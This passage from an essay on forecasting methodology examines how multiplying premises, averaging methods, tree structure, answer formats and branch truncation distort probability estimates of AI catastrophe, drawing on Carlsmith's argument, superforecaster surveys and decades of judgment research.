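Carlsmith warned that forecasters may treat the premises as less connected than they are, that extra premises tend to lower the answer, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. He therefore called his figure a lower bound, and would add one or two percentage points for all the scenarios that do not fit the premises. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. If incentives made no difference at all, leaving out that premise would raise his product from 5.1% to 6.4%.

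He also tried the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, close to his original six-step result. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps matters little, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the versions consistent with one another. He did the same when he reworded the premises to describe things going well. He also warns that a single premise in a short argument can hide several conditions that all have to hold.

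His 5% was never very stable. The lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%. Raising the 65%s to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the 40%s to 46% would be enough to double the product.

### Is the superforecasters' answer 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%?

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when they gave a single probability that all six would be true, their median was 1%. In answer to two other questions, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that AGI arriving by then would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying those gives 2.4%.

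The three numbers do not prove that multiplying makes estimates too low, because they measure different things. The 2.4% includes an extra 130 years in which a catastrophe could happen. It also covers any catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, whether or not it follows Carlsmith's premises, but leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. The definitions differ too. The superforecasters gave the advanced systems in Carlsmith's first premise an 80% chance, and thought AGI by 2070 only half as likely.

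The 0.2% and the 1% refer to the same event, but the product of the median estimates for each step need not equal the median of each person's product. Suppose three people judge two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the last says 20% and 20%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. A fair comparison would compare each superforecaster's product with her own direct estimate.

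Timidity is a poor explanation for the gap, because the superforecasters' last three probabilities are all below 50%, and moving them towards the middle would have raised the product. Poor conditioning is more plausible. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, it is probably harder to stop than most superforecasters expect. The 1% figure may also be too high.

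The table shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and the last three about a fiftieth of his. The last premise is also partly an ethical question about how bad a world run by AIs would be, and skill at forecasting may not help much with that. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity.

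### Averaging people who disagree

Forecasters also have to combine their answers, and their choice of method can affect the result more than anything discussed so far. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The two means barely differ when people roughly agree, but can differ several-fold when they don't. For 20% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 25.0% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24.7%. For 10% and 0.1%, the results are 5.05% and 1.0%.

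The choice of average changed the result of an essay entered in a 2022 contest on AI risk. Its writer asked 42 readers of AI risk forums for their probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The essay took the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 products and reported 1.6%. A critic took the arithmetic mean of the same products and got 9.65%.

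Picking answers at random also broke the link between one person's answers. When the writer later multiplied each person's own answers, the results were higher:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers picked at random from different people | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The same conditioning error occurs when forecasts from different people are mixed. If one person gives all six steps 90% and another gives them all 30%, their own products are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If each step's probability is instead drawn at random from either person, the products average only 5%, because most of the mixtures describe a view that neither person holds. Real forecasters do seem to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the probabilities were positively correlated for 13 of the 15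 pairs of premises, though there were few reviewers.

Random mixing is therefore hard to defend, but the choice between the arithmetic and geometric means is disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a factory fits a valve that fails 10% of the time or one that fails 0.1% of the time. The chance of failure is the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, and an insurer who set prices using the geometric mean, 1%, would lose money on average. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that combining forecasters' estimates is different from averaging over a coin toss. In two large comparisons of past forecasts, the geometric mean did better than either the arithmetic mean or the median. It also keeps one person's high estimate from dominating the result. If one expert in ten says 50%, the arithmetic mean cannot be lower than 5%, even if the other nine think the event is practically impossible.

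One of those defenders suggests using the arithmetic mean to combine rival models, only one of which can be correct, and the geometric mean to combine estimates from people who have each already weighed all the arguments. That rule seems right. The forum readers look more like the first case, because someone who gives every step a high number and someone who gives every step a low one probably have different pictures of AI. The higher figures therefore describe this group's beliefs better, although the group may not be representative, since its members cared enough about AI risk to answer a survey on it.

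The geometric mean does not always produce small numbers. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, dropped its highest and lowest forecasts, took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, and got a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The gap between that and the superforecasters' 1% comes from who is in each group and what they believe, so changing the averaging method will not close it.

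### Direct estimates are often too high

If a product is lower than a direct estimate, the direct estimate may be wrong. The chain rule is a theorem, so correct conditional probabilities always multiply to the correct answer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

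People have a poor record of directly judging how likely several things are to happen together. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen, wording the question in several ways. The combination can't be more likely than its least likely event, but fewer than half consistently followed this rule. Overall, the group greatly overestimated the combined probabilities. Those who followed the rule still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities, which matters for AI risk, where many estimates are small.

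Nilsson and colleagues found that people make those errors even after learning from experience how likely the parts are. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with a different share of solid and striped ones. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind from one box, and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates for one box were about 3 or 4 percentage points too high on average. For two boxes they were 17 or 18 points too high, and watching more draws did not help.

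In the second experiment, 41 students did a similar task. About half could see their single-box estimates on the screen while they judged the pairs, and the others had to remember them. Estimates for the pairs were 19 to 22 points too high among students who relied on memory and 6 to 10 points too high among those who could see the numbers. Seeing the single-box estimates removed more than half of the error, even though nobody told the students to multiply.

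Most of those who relied on memory seem to have averaged the two probabilities. Their answers fitted a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the smaller probability and 20% on the larger. For two events with probabilities of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, but the right answer is 40%. An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so averaging makes a combination look too likely.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the mistake to random errors in otherwise correct reasoning, which sometimes lead people to rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts. If that were the cause, nobody should make the mistake more than half the time on average. The marble experiments fit this explanation badly. By the end of the second experiment, six of the 20 students who could see their estimates were making the mistake on more than 90% of the questions, and doing so very consistently.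 Students whose answers varied more from one attempt to the next were no more likely to make it. The cause matters because combining a group's forecasts tends to cancel out random errors but not a mistake that its members share.

The steps to an AI catastrophe are linked, unlike marbles drawn from different boxes, and the people who estimate them have often argued about them for years, whereas most students have no strong opinions about marbles. So these experiments cannot show whether the superforecasters' 1% is too high, or by how much. They do show that the gap between a product of 0.2% and a direct estimate of 1% could arise because the product is too low, the direct estimate is too high, or both.

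### The missing experiment

Separating these possibilities would require randomly assigning forecasters either to multiply steps or to answer directly, and no published experiment on AI risk seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from people who did both. The 42 forum readers' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their steps, but each reader could see one answer while giving the other. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether their products differed from what they would have said directly, but they had already worked through the premises, so their direct answers were no longer independent of them.

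The experiment would be easy to run but hard to score. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) observes that there is little empirical evidence on which to base estimates of AI catastrophe. Researchers could instead use other events that need several steps, such as a new drug passing each phase of its trials or a bill passing both houses of a parliament. One group would estimate the probability of the whole event, another would estimate three steps, and another would estimate ten steps covering the same ground. If timidity is the main problem, the ten-step group should give the lowest combined estimate when the steps are likely and the highest when they are unlikely. If people fail to update, forecasters who are told that the earlier steps have already happened should answer the same question differently from forecasters who are asked to imagine it.

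Until someone does this, a forecaster can give both the multiplied and the direct estimate and explain the gap. Suppose a superforecaster's steps multiply to 0.2%, but her direct estimate is 1%. She can ask which steps she would consider more likely if she had just watched the earlier ones happen, and which steps the outcome doesn't require. If these corrections are enough to reach 1%, she should change the steps, but if she finds none, she should lower her direct estimate.

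## How do the branches on display change the estimate?

People judge the possibilities a tree shows differently from the ones it leaves out, so a tree can distort a forecast before anyone does any arithmetic. The estimate can come out too low or too high, depending on which branches the tree includes and how finely it divides them.

### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether the branches on display change the estimate in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They describe the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many delays each cause accounted for. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three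 of the named causes removed, and should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
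| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the first shortened tree assigned only about 6 of the missing 39 percentage points to "all other problems", and those who saw the second assigned 15 of 53. They gave the rest to the causes still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% although the students had no new information about batteries.

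Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5% when it should have had 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to that category and the students moved 16%. But mechanics who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition, and those who saw the tree without it still did not fully allow for it. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

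A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. This finding matters more for estimates of AI risk, because people usually quote the total.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may file them under a branch that is still there (a dead starter motor might be counted as a battery problem), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. The first was the main cause, and confusion about where causes belong also contributed.

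The "correct" figures in the table come from the students who saw the full tree, not from repair records. So the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent, but the full-tree group may have assigned too much probability to the causes on its list. The experiment still gives a reason to distrust a small remainder branch, because "All other problems" was two to three times too small by the full-tree group's figures in all three comparisons. But an analyst can't simply triple the remainder in a tree of AI dangers, because the researchers knew which causes they had removed, and nobody knows how much an AI tree leaves out.

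### More detail, more probability

Naming a possibility tends to raise the probability people assign to it, which complicates the obvious remedy of asking them to name the missing possibilities and judge each one.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

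P(A) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

People usually give an event more support when someone spells out its parts than when the description is vague. Suppose a forecaster gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" a support of 98, for a probability of 2%. If the forecaster instead considers a cyberattack, an engineered disease and an AI takeover separately, each might get a support of 2, which raises the probability to 6 ÷ 104, or 5.8%. Detail on the other side has the opposite effect. If thinking about treaties, safer designs and technical limits raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 150, the original 2% falls to 1.3%.

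Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these cover the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

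In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the likelihood of only one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

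Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the probabilities sum to 164%. Each doctor gave too much probability to the outcome named in the question and too little to the ones it didn't name. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. So the excess appeared here only when there were more than two possibilities.

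The effect extends to decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a woman with a fever and a headache to medical students. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other conditions. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

### Ten routes at 1% each

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. An analyst then shows her ten routes to one, none of which overlap. Each seems unlikely but not absurd, so she gives each 1%. Her probabilities now add to 10%, five times her direct estimate. To be consistent with that estimate, the ten probabilities would have to average 0.2%, and few people have a feel for the difference between 0.2% and 1%.

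Critics of the case for AI doom can therefore reverse Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplied stages, because giving slightly too much probability to each of many separate routes produces a large total. People rarely write out the sum. More often they call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many things could go wrong, and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

The criticism holds only if the individual probabilities are too high, because correct probabilities for separate routes add up to the correct total. The Tel Aviv figures suggest they often will be too high. But someone who raises her estimate from 2% to 10% after considering ten routes may also have learned something, if her first estimate overlooked half of them.

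People who have little idea how likely the branches are may start by giving each an equal share. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever events the analyst lists, and suggested that people start there and adjust too little. They call the result partition dependence. The Stanford doctors' figures for gastroenteritis are close to equal shares, at 31% when it was one of three options and 16% when it was one of six.

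Even the wording of a question can change how many options people consider. If people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they may think of two cases, yes and no, and start from a probability near one half. If they are asked whether the hottest day of next week will be Sunday, they may compare Sunday with each of the other six days and start near one seventh, according to *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*.

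A simple model shows how this could affect the forecaster's estimate. Suppose she always believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%, split equally among the ten routes, but each probability she states is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on her own belief and 10% on an equal share for every branch on display.

| Endings on display | Equal share of each | Her total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
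| One for catastrophe, one for none | 50% | 6.8% |
| Ten for catastrophe, one for none | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| One for catastrophe, ten for none | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Ten for catastrophe, ten for none | 5% | 6.8% |

With ten routes to catastrophe and one ending without it, she gives each route about 1.1%, much like the cautious 1% in the example. Whoever draws the diagram can move her total for catastrophe between 2.7% and 10.9% without giving her any evidence. Dividing both sides equally gives neither an advantage, which fits Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Trees of AI risk usually give danger many branches and safety only one.

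*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this form to look for ways to reduce the bias. In this model, a constant pull cancels out when the analyst subtracts one estimate from another. Asked two yes/no questions, the forecaster would give 5.54% to "one of routes 1, 2 and 3" and 5.36% to "one of routes 2 and 3". The difference, 0.18%, is close to the 0.2% she believes for route 1. But real people can't reliably tell 5.54% from 5.36%, so the method is better suited to branches of 10% or more.

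### Experts who imagined Canada falling apart

Philip Tetlock, who studies how well experts predict political events, tested the scenario exercises that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Experts worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. After the Canada exercise, the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%.

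Dividing every probability by 1.58 brings a total of 158% down to 100%, but it doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert begins with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and 80% that it doesn't. After imagining Quebec's departure and what Alberta might do next, she gives 70% and 88%. Dividing by 1.58 turns these into 44% and 56%, so her estimate for a break-up is still more than double the original.

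The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that never happened. It affected open-minded experts on the country in question the most, probably because they knew enough to make each story convincing. Tetlock calls open-minded forecasters foxes, and they usually forecast better than people with one big theory. The exercise covered only two countries, and both stayed fairly stable, so raising the probability of change was bound to reduce accuracy. If Canada had broken up, the experts who raised their probabilities would have scored better, although a total of 158% would still have been incoherent.

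Makers of AI scenarios ask specialists to imagine unusual futures in detail, which can make those futures seem more likely. To check for this, an organiser can record each person's probabilities before the first story and again at the end. If every outcome now seems more likely, the vividness of the stories, as well as the information in them, has affected the estimates.

### Small numbers that lower the total

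So far, people have had to supply the probabilities themselves. Readers of a finished tree are given the numbers, and they seem to make the opposite mistake.

*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports seven main experiments, mostly about made-up health risks. In the first, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. One group read that a single type of flea caused it, another read the names of seven types, and the last read the seven names with their individual probabilities (such as 8%), which added up to 58%. They all then rated how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Naming the fleas raised the average rating from 56 to 61, as support theory predicts, but adding their probabilities lowered it to 48.

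Six of the seven experiments measured perceived likelihood:

| Risk | Stated total | Causes | Total only | Causes named | Causes with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from fleas | 58% | 7 | 56 | 61 | 48 |
| Turmeric affects the immune system | 70% | 6 | 76 | not tested | 72 |
| Headache from a medicine | 70% | 2 | 75 | not tested | 69 |
| Pollen allergy | 86% | 2 | 77 | not tested | 70 |
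| Headache from a medicine | 58% | 9 | 59 | 66 | 54 |
| Harm from too little vitamin B12 | 96% | 21 | 79 | not tested | 54 |

The first headache experiment had the oddest result. Some people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of patients through one protein. Others read that it also caused headaches in another 0.001% through a second protein. The second group rated a headache less likely, so adding a nearly impossible branch lowered the estimate even though it slightly raised the total probability.

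To find out why, Karmarkar and Kupor asked people in the second headache experiment to write down their thoughts. Among those who saw the separate probabilities, 16% of the thoughts were about why a headache was unlikely, compared with 10% among those who saw only the total. The researchers think people combine such impressions in a way closer to averaging than to adding. Averaging made Nilsson's students overestimate the probability of pairs of marbles, but here it makes people underestimate the chance of a headache, because any one of the causes would be enough to produce one.

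A slider without numbers measures how likely something feels, which isn't quite the same as a probability. People who saw turmeric's six separate probabilities moved the slider to 72, while those who saw only the total moved it to 76. The stated probability was 70%, so a lower estimate isn't necessarily less accurate. The participants were paid online workers with nothing at stake, but seeing the separate probabilities also affected their choices. In the vitamin experiment, 43.5% of those who saw the 21 separate probabilities asked where to buy B12, compared with 50.5% of those who saw the total. In the seventh experiment, on a flea infection with a 74% chance, people who saw the separate probabilities chose to buy an average of 6.9 grams of a protective spice, compared with 7.6 grams for those who saw the total.

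### Who fills in the numbers

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different tasks. People who must come up with a probability for each named branch will probably give the set too much, while people who read a finished set of small probabilities will probably underestimate their total. When a list is incomplete, the person who made it is likely to give the remainder branch too little probability, and the total may fall as well.

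All of these effects can occur in a single tree. Suppose ten experts each put 1% on each of ten routes to catastrophe, when the right figure for each was 0.2%, and publish a total of 10%. A minister who sees the column of 1%s may conclude that the danger is remote. Her impression might be close to the right answer, but only by luck, and if the experts had been more careful, it would have been too low. Printing the total prominently is sensible but won't fix the problem, since everyone in the flea experiment had read that the total was 58%.

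The direction of the change is harder to predict when the diagram shows only some examples. Earlier research cited by Karmarkar and Kupor found that listing a few members of a category can make the whole category seem less likely, because the examples draw attention away from everything else. A leaflet whose only examples of AI catastrophe are far-fetched might therefore reassure its readers. Even when a question has only two possible answers, the probabilities people give them may not add to 100%. Support theory predicts that they will, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, allows for other totals, and its experiments produced totals both above and below 100%.

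An analyst who doesn't know which way a display will shift estimates can give one group of experts a tree with the dangers split finely and another group a tree with the safe outcomes split finely. She can then compare the total probability each group gives to the dangers. If the groups say 11% and 3%, most of the difference comes from how the tree was drawn, and neither number deserves much confidence. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help, since *Support Theory* reports that estimates for the parts then exceed the estimate for the whole by less.

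There will still be futures that nobody listed. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that standard probability methods assume a complete and agreed list of outcomes, but that lists in practical forecasting are often incomplete or disputed. Splitting probability equally among the branches doesn't solve this, because there is no natural way to count the ways AI might turn out well.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

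The answer format matters as much as the branches when a probability is very small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 912 members of the public, all college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples that ran from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the original medians.

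A change of mind can't plausibly explain that difference. Most people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries, so each format suggests a range of sensible answers. The median answer of 1 in 15 million was just below the probability of the rarest example. The survey changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. An experiment could do so by showing the same ten examples to one group as percentages and to another as odds.

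One of the institute's researchers thought the effect would be smaller among AI experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to thinking about probability. That seems right, but a distortion much smaller than 750,000-fold could still be enormous. If changing the form moved the superforecasters' estimates by even a factor of ten, it would matter more than most of the corrections for poor conditioning.

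Unlike estimates of extinction risk, estimates of how deadly an illness is can be checked against records. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were, with each group asked a different question. The table gives the groups' typical answers, converted to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
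| Of every 100,000 people who have it, how many die? | 393 | 487 | 10,889 |
| This many people had it. How many died? | 6 | 101 | 10,475 |
| For each person who died, how many survived? | 26 | 52 | 160 |
| This many people died. How many others had it and survived? | 511 | 5,666 | 21,749 |
| **Actual rate** | **1** | **800** | **37,500** |

The answers for influenza differ by a factor of 85 and those for cancer by a factor of 136. The second question came closest for influenza, the first for diabetes and the last for cancer, so an analyst can't solve the problem by settling on one wording.

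All four groups overestimated influenza, which fits a wider pattern. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Participants estimated American deaths from botulism at 183 a year when there were about two, and deaths from heart disease at about 24,000 when there were 738,000. Those who gave yearly totals had first read that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and their estimates for other causes probably stayed too close to that figure.

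The probability an expert gives a nearly negligible branch may therefore depend mostly on whether the form asks for percentages or odds. If a tree has 60 far-fetched branches and she writes 0.1% for each, together they contribute 6% to the total. If she writes odds of 1 in a million for each, they contribute 0.006%, though she may consider the branches just as unlikely in both cases. It is safer to combine them into one branch, ask for its probability in both formats, and report the range of answers. Where there are accident records or other data for a comparable event, the analyst should start from those.

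The problem also affects which questions stay in a conditional tree. One superforecaster's answers gave the AI lock-out question a score of 25%, which depended on their estimate of a 0.5% chance of a lock-out. If they had thought in odds and put that chance at 1 in 10,000, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the score would have been about 0.5%.

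## Which unlikely branches can be cut?

The usual way to prune a tree with dozens of far-fetched branches is truncation, which means dropping every path whose probability falls below a chosen cutoff. Dropping one unlikely path does little damage, but many unlikely paths can have a higher combined probability than the likely ones.

Cutting unlikely branches can remove most of the risk from a tree. Suppose one path to a catastrophe has a probability of 2% and forty other paths have a probability of 0.1% each, for a total risk of 6%. A cutoff of 0.5% removes the forty smaller paths. Each is only a twentieth as likely as the path that stays, but together they make up two thirds of the risk, so the tree shows a risk of only 2%.

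The effect of a cutoff also depends on how finely the tree is divided. If a colleague splits the 2% path into five versions at 0.4% each, according to where the trouble starts, the same cutoff removes those too and the estimated risk falls to zero. Suppose each question in the six-question tree of AI futures has one answer with a 60% chance and two with 20% each. A cutoff of 0.5% keeps 73 of the 729 paths. The other 656 together hold 46% of the probability, although none is likelier than 0.2%.

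A cutoff on probability also ignores how much harm each path would do. The table gives invented figures for a cybersecurity agency. Expected damage is the probability multiplied by the damage.

| Path | Probability | Damage | Expected damage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of fraud | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million | 7% |
| Long hospital outage | 5% | $10 billion | $500 million | 18% |
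| One bank's systems fail | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | 1% |
| Nationwide power failure | 0.4% | $500 billion | $2 billion | 74% |

A cutoff of 0.5% would remove the power failure and keep the bank failure, which is five times as likely but hardly affects the total.

### How reactor analysts choose a cutoff

A model of a nuclear reactor can contain thousands of component failures, too many for any computer to list every combination. Each further failure makes a combination less likely, so the software drops a combination once its probability falls below a set cutoff. The total risk from the dropped combinations is then unknown.

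To check that a cutoff is low enough, analysts lower it by a factor of ten, recalculate the total, and repeat until the total hardly changes. The NRC's *RG 1.200*, a guide to when such a model is good enough for regulatory decisions, calls for a cutoff at which the results are "stable with respect to further reduction in the truncation value" and no significant accident sequence drops out. It refers to ASME/ANS RA-Sa-2009, a standard from two American engineering societies. In that standard's example of sufficient stability, each tenfold reduction changes the frequency of core damage by less than the one before, and the last changes it by less than 5%.

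With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

| Cutoff, per year | Core damage accidents per million years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 6.1 | |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.6 | +41% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.6 | +12% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 9.9 | +3% |

The analyst can stop at the last row. She would have missed more than a third of the risk if she had stopped at the first. The cutoff has to depend on the plant, because a frequency that is negligible compared with an old reactor's total may be a large part of a safer reactor's total. The NRC notes that analysts may have to adjust the value they use to screen out events for new designs with much lower risk.

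### Where the test breaks down for AI

Reactor analysts truncate trees to save computing time, but people who cut trees of AI futures usually want to make fewer judgements. The convergence test can't help with that. It calculates the paths below the cutoff to show that they hardly matter, so someone would have to estimate them all first.

The paths beyond a branch can't add up to more than the probability of reaching it, so a forecaster can skip further judgements about very unlikely branches. If a branch has a probability of 0.01%, she can leave it undivided or drop it, and lose at most 0.01% of the total probability. Dividing a larger branch before applying a cutoff can discard much more. The earlier forecaster gave 6% to the branch with abrupt progress, a single leading company and few binding rules. Three more questions would divide that branch into 27 paths averaging 0.22%, and a 0.5%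 cutoff might remove most of them. If she stops asking questions at that branch instead, she keeps one ending with the full 6%.

A total can also look stable by accident. In the forty-path example, an analyst who tries cutoffs of 15%, 1.5% and 0.15% gets totals of 0%, 2% and 2%. The last reduction changed nothing, so she can stop by the engineers' test, but the next one would have raised the total to 6%. Totals in reactor models seldom jump like this, because the probabilities of the many combinations range fairly smoothly from large to tiny. When people estimate probabilities by judgment, they tend to choose round numbers such as 1% and 0.1%, and as a result many paths fall below a cutoff together.

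The forty small probabilities are also hard to judge, as the extinction surveys showed. The total risk is 2.4% if the right figure for each is 0.01%, and 14% if it is 0.3%. Lowering the cutoff does not correct such errors.

The most serious problem is that the test covers only the paths on the list. If there are ten more paths at 0.1% each that nobody thought of, the true risk is 7%, but the total will still settle at 6%. Reactor engineers reduce this problem by surveying a wide range of hazards, including fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, and NRC guidance treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty. An analyst can justify leaving something out with a bounding analysis, which shows that it would not matter even under pessimistic assumptions. Otherwise, she can limit the decision to what the model covers.

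AI analysts could follow both pieces of advice, but they have no comparable list of hazards to start from. The reactor models that *RG 1.200* describes also leave out sabotage and other malicious acts, whereas all nine cyberattack scenarios that SaferAI modelled involve deliberate attackers.

Reactors also change slowly, and the NRC expects the risk model to match the plant as it is built and run. But Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of its dangers. A path that had a 0.1% chance when the analyst deleted it might have a 2% chance a year later. She should therefore keep a list of her deletions and review it whenever a much more capable system appears.

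### Merging paths and passing on their probability

Scenario reduction shrinks a tree without losing any probability. It comes from stochastic programming, a field of mathematics for choosing an action now when its results depend on uncertain future events. For example, an electricity company has to decide today which power stations to start for tomorrow, before it knows how much power customers will use. It may have thousands of scenarios for tomorrow's demand, too many for a computer to find the best plan. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (2003), Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch asked which smaller set of scenarios, with which new probabilities, would be closest to the original.

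The method needs a measure of how far apart any two scenarios are. The distance between the full set and the reduced one is then

sum over dropped scenarios of (probability × distance to the nearest kept scenario)

Once the analyst has decided which scenarios to keep, she can calculate their best new probabilities without a search. Dupačová and colleagues proved that she should add each dropped scenario's whole probability to that of the nearest kept one, which keeps the total at 100%.

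To choose the scenarios, she can use an algorithm called forward selection:

1. Find the single scenario that would give the smallest distance if she kept only that one.
2. Add whichever other scenario reduces the distance most.
3. Repeat until she has as many scenarios as she wants.

This always finds the best choice of one scenario. For larger sets it is a good shortcut that may miss the best combination.

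Suppose the labour ministry has five scenarios for the share of office jobs lost in the next five years and wants to keep only two. It measures distance as the difference in percentage points. Forward selection first picks the 5% loss, which leaves a distance of 7.3 points, and then the 30% loss, which reduces the distance to 2.3. The table compares this result with keeping the two likeliest scenarios and scaling up their probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

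| Office jobs lost | Original probability | Two likeliest | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 54% | |
| 5% | 30% | 46% | 80% |
| 8% | 15% | | |
| 30% | 12% | | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | | |
| **Average loss** | **10.2%** | **3.4%** | **10.0%** |

By keeping the likeliest scenarios, the ministry loses every future with mass unemployment. Merging keeps a 20% chance of one.

Merging preserves the total probability, but it can change the amount of harm in the scenarios. In the example, merging turned the futures in which 40% of jobs disappear into futures in which 30% do. If the ministry could cope with 30% but not with 40%, it should keep the worse future separate, even if that means having a third scenario.

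A smaller set of scenarios loses more accuracy on some problems than on others. Dupačová and colleagues removed half of a scenario tree for electricity demand and kept about 90% of its relative accuracy. But *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (2022) describes a study of power systems in which reduction saved a lot of computing time but made the results much less accurate for some problems.

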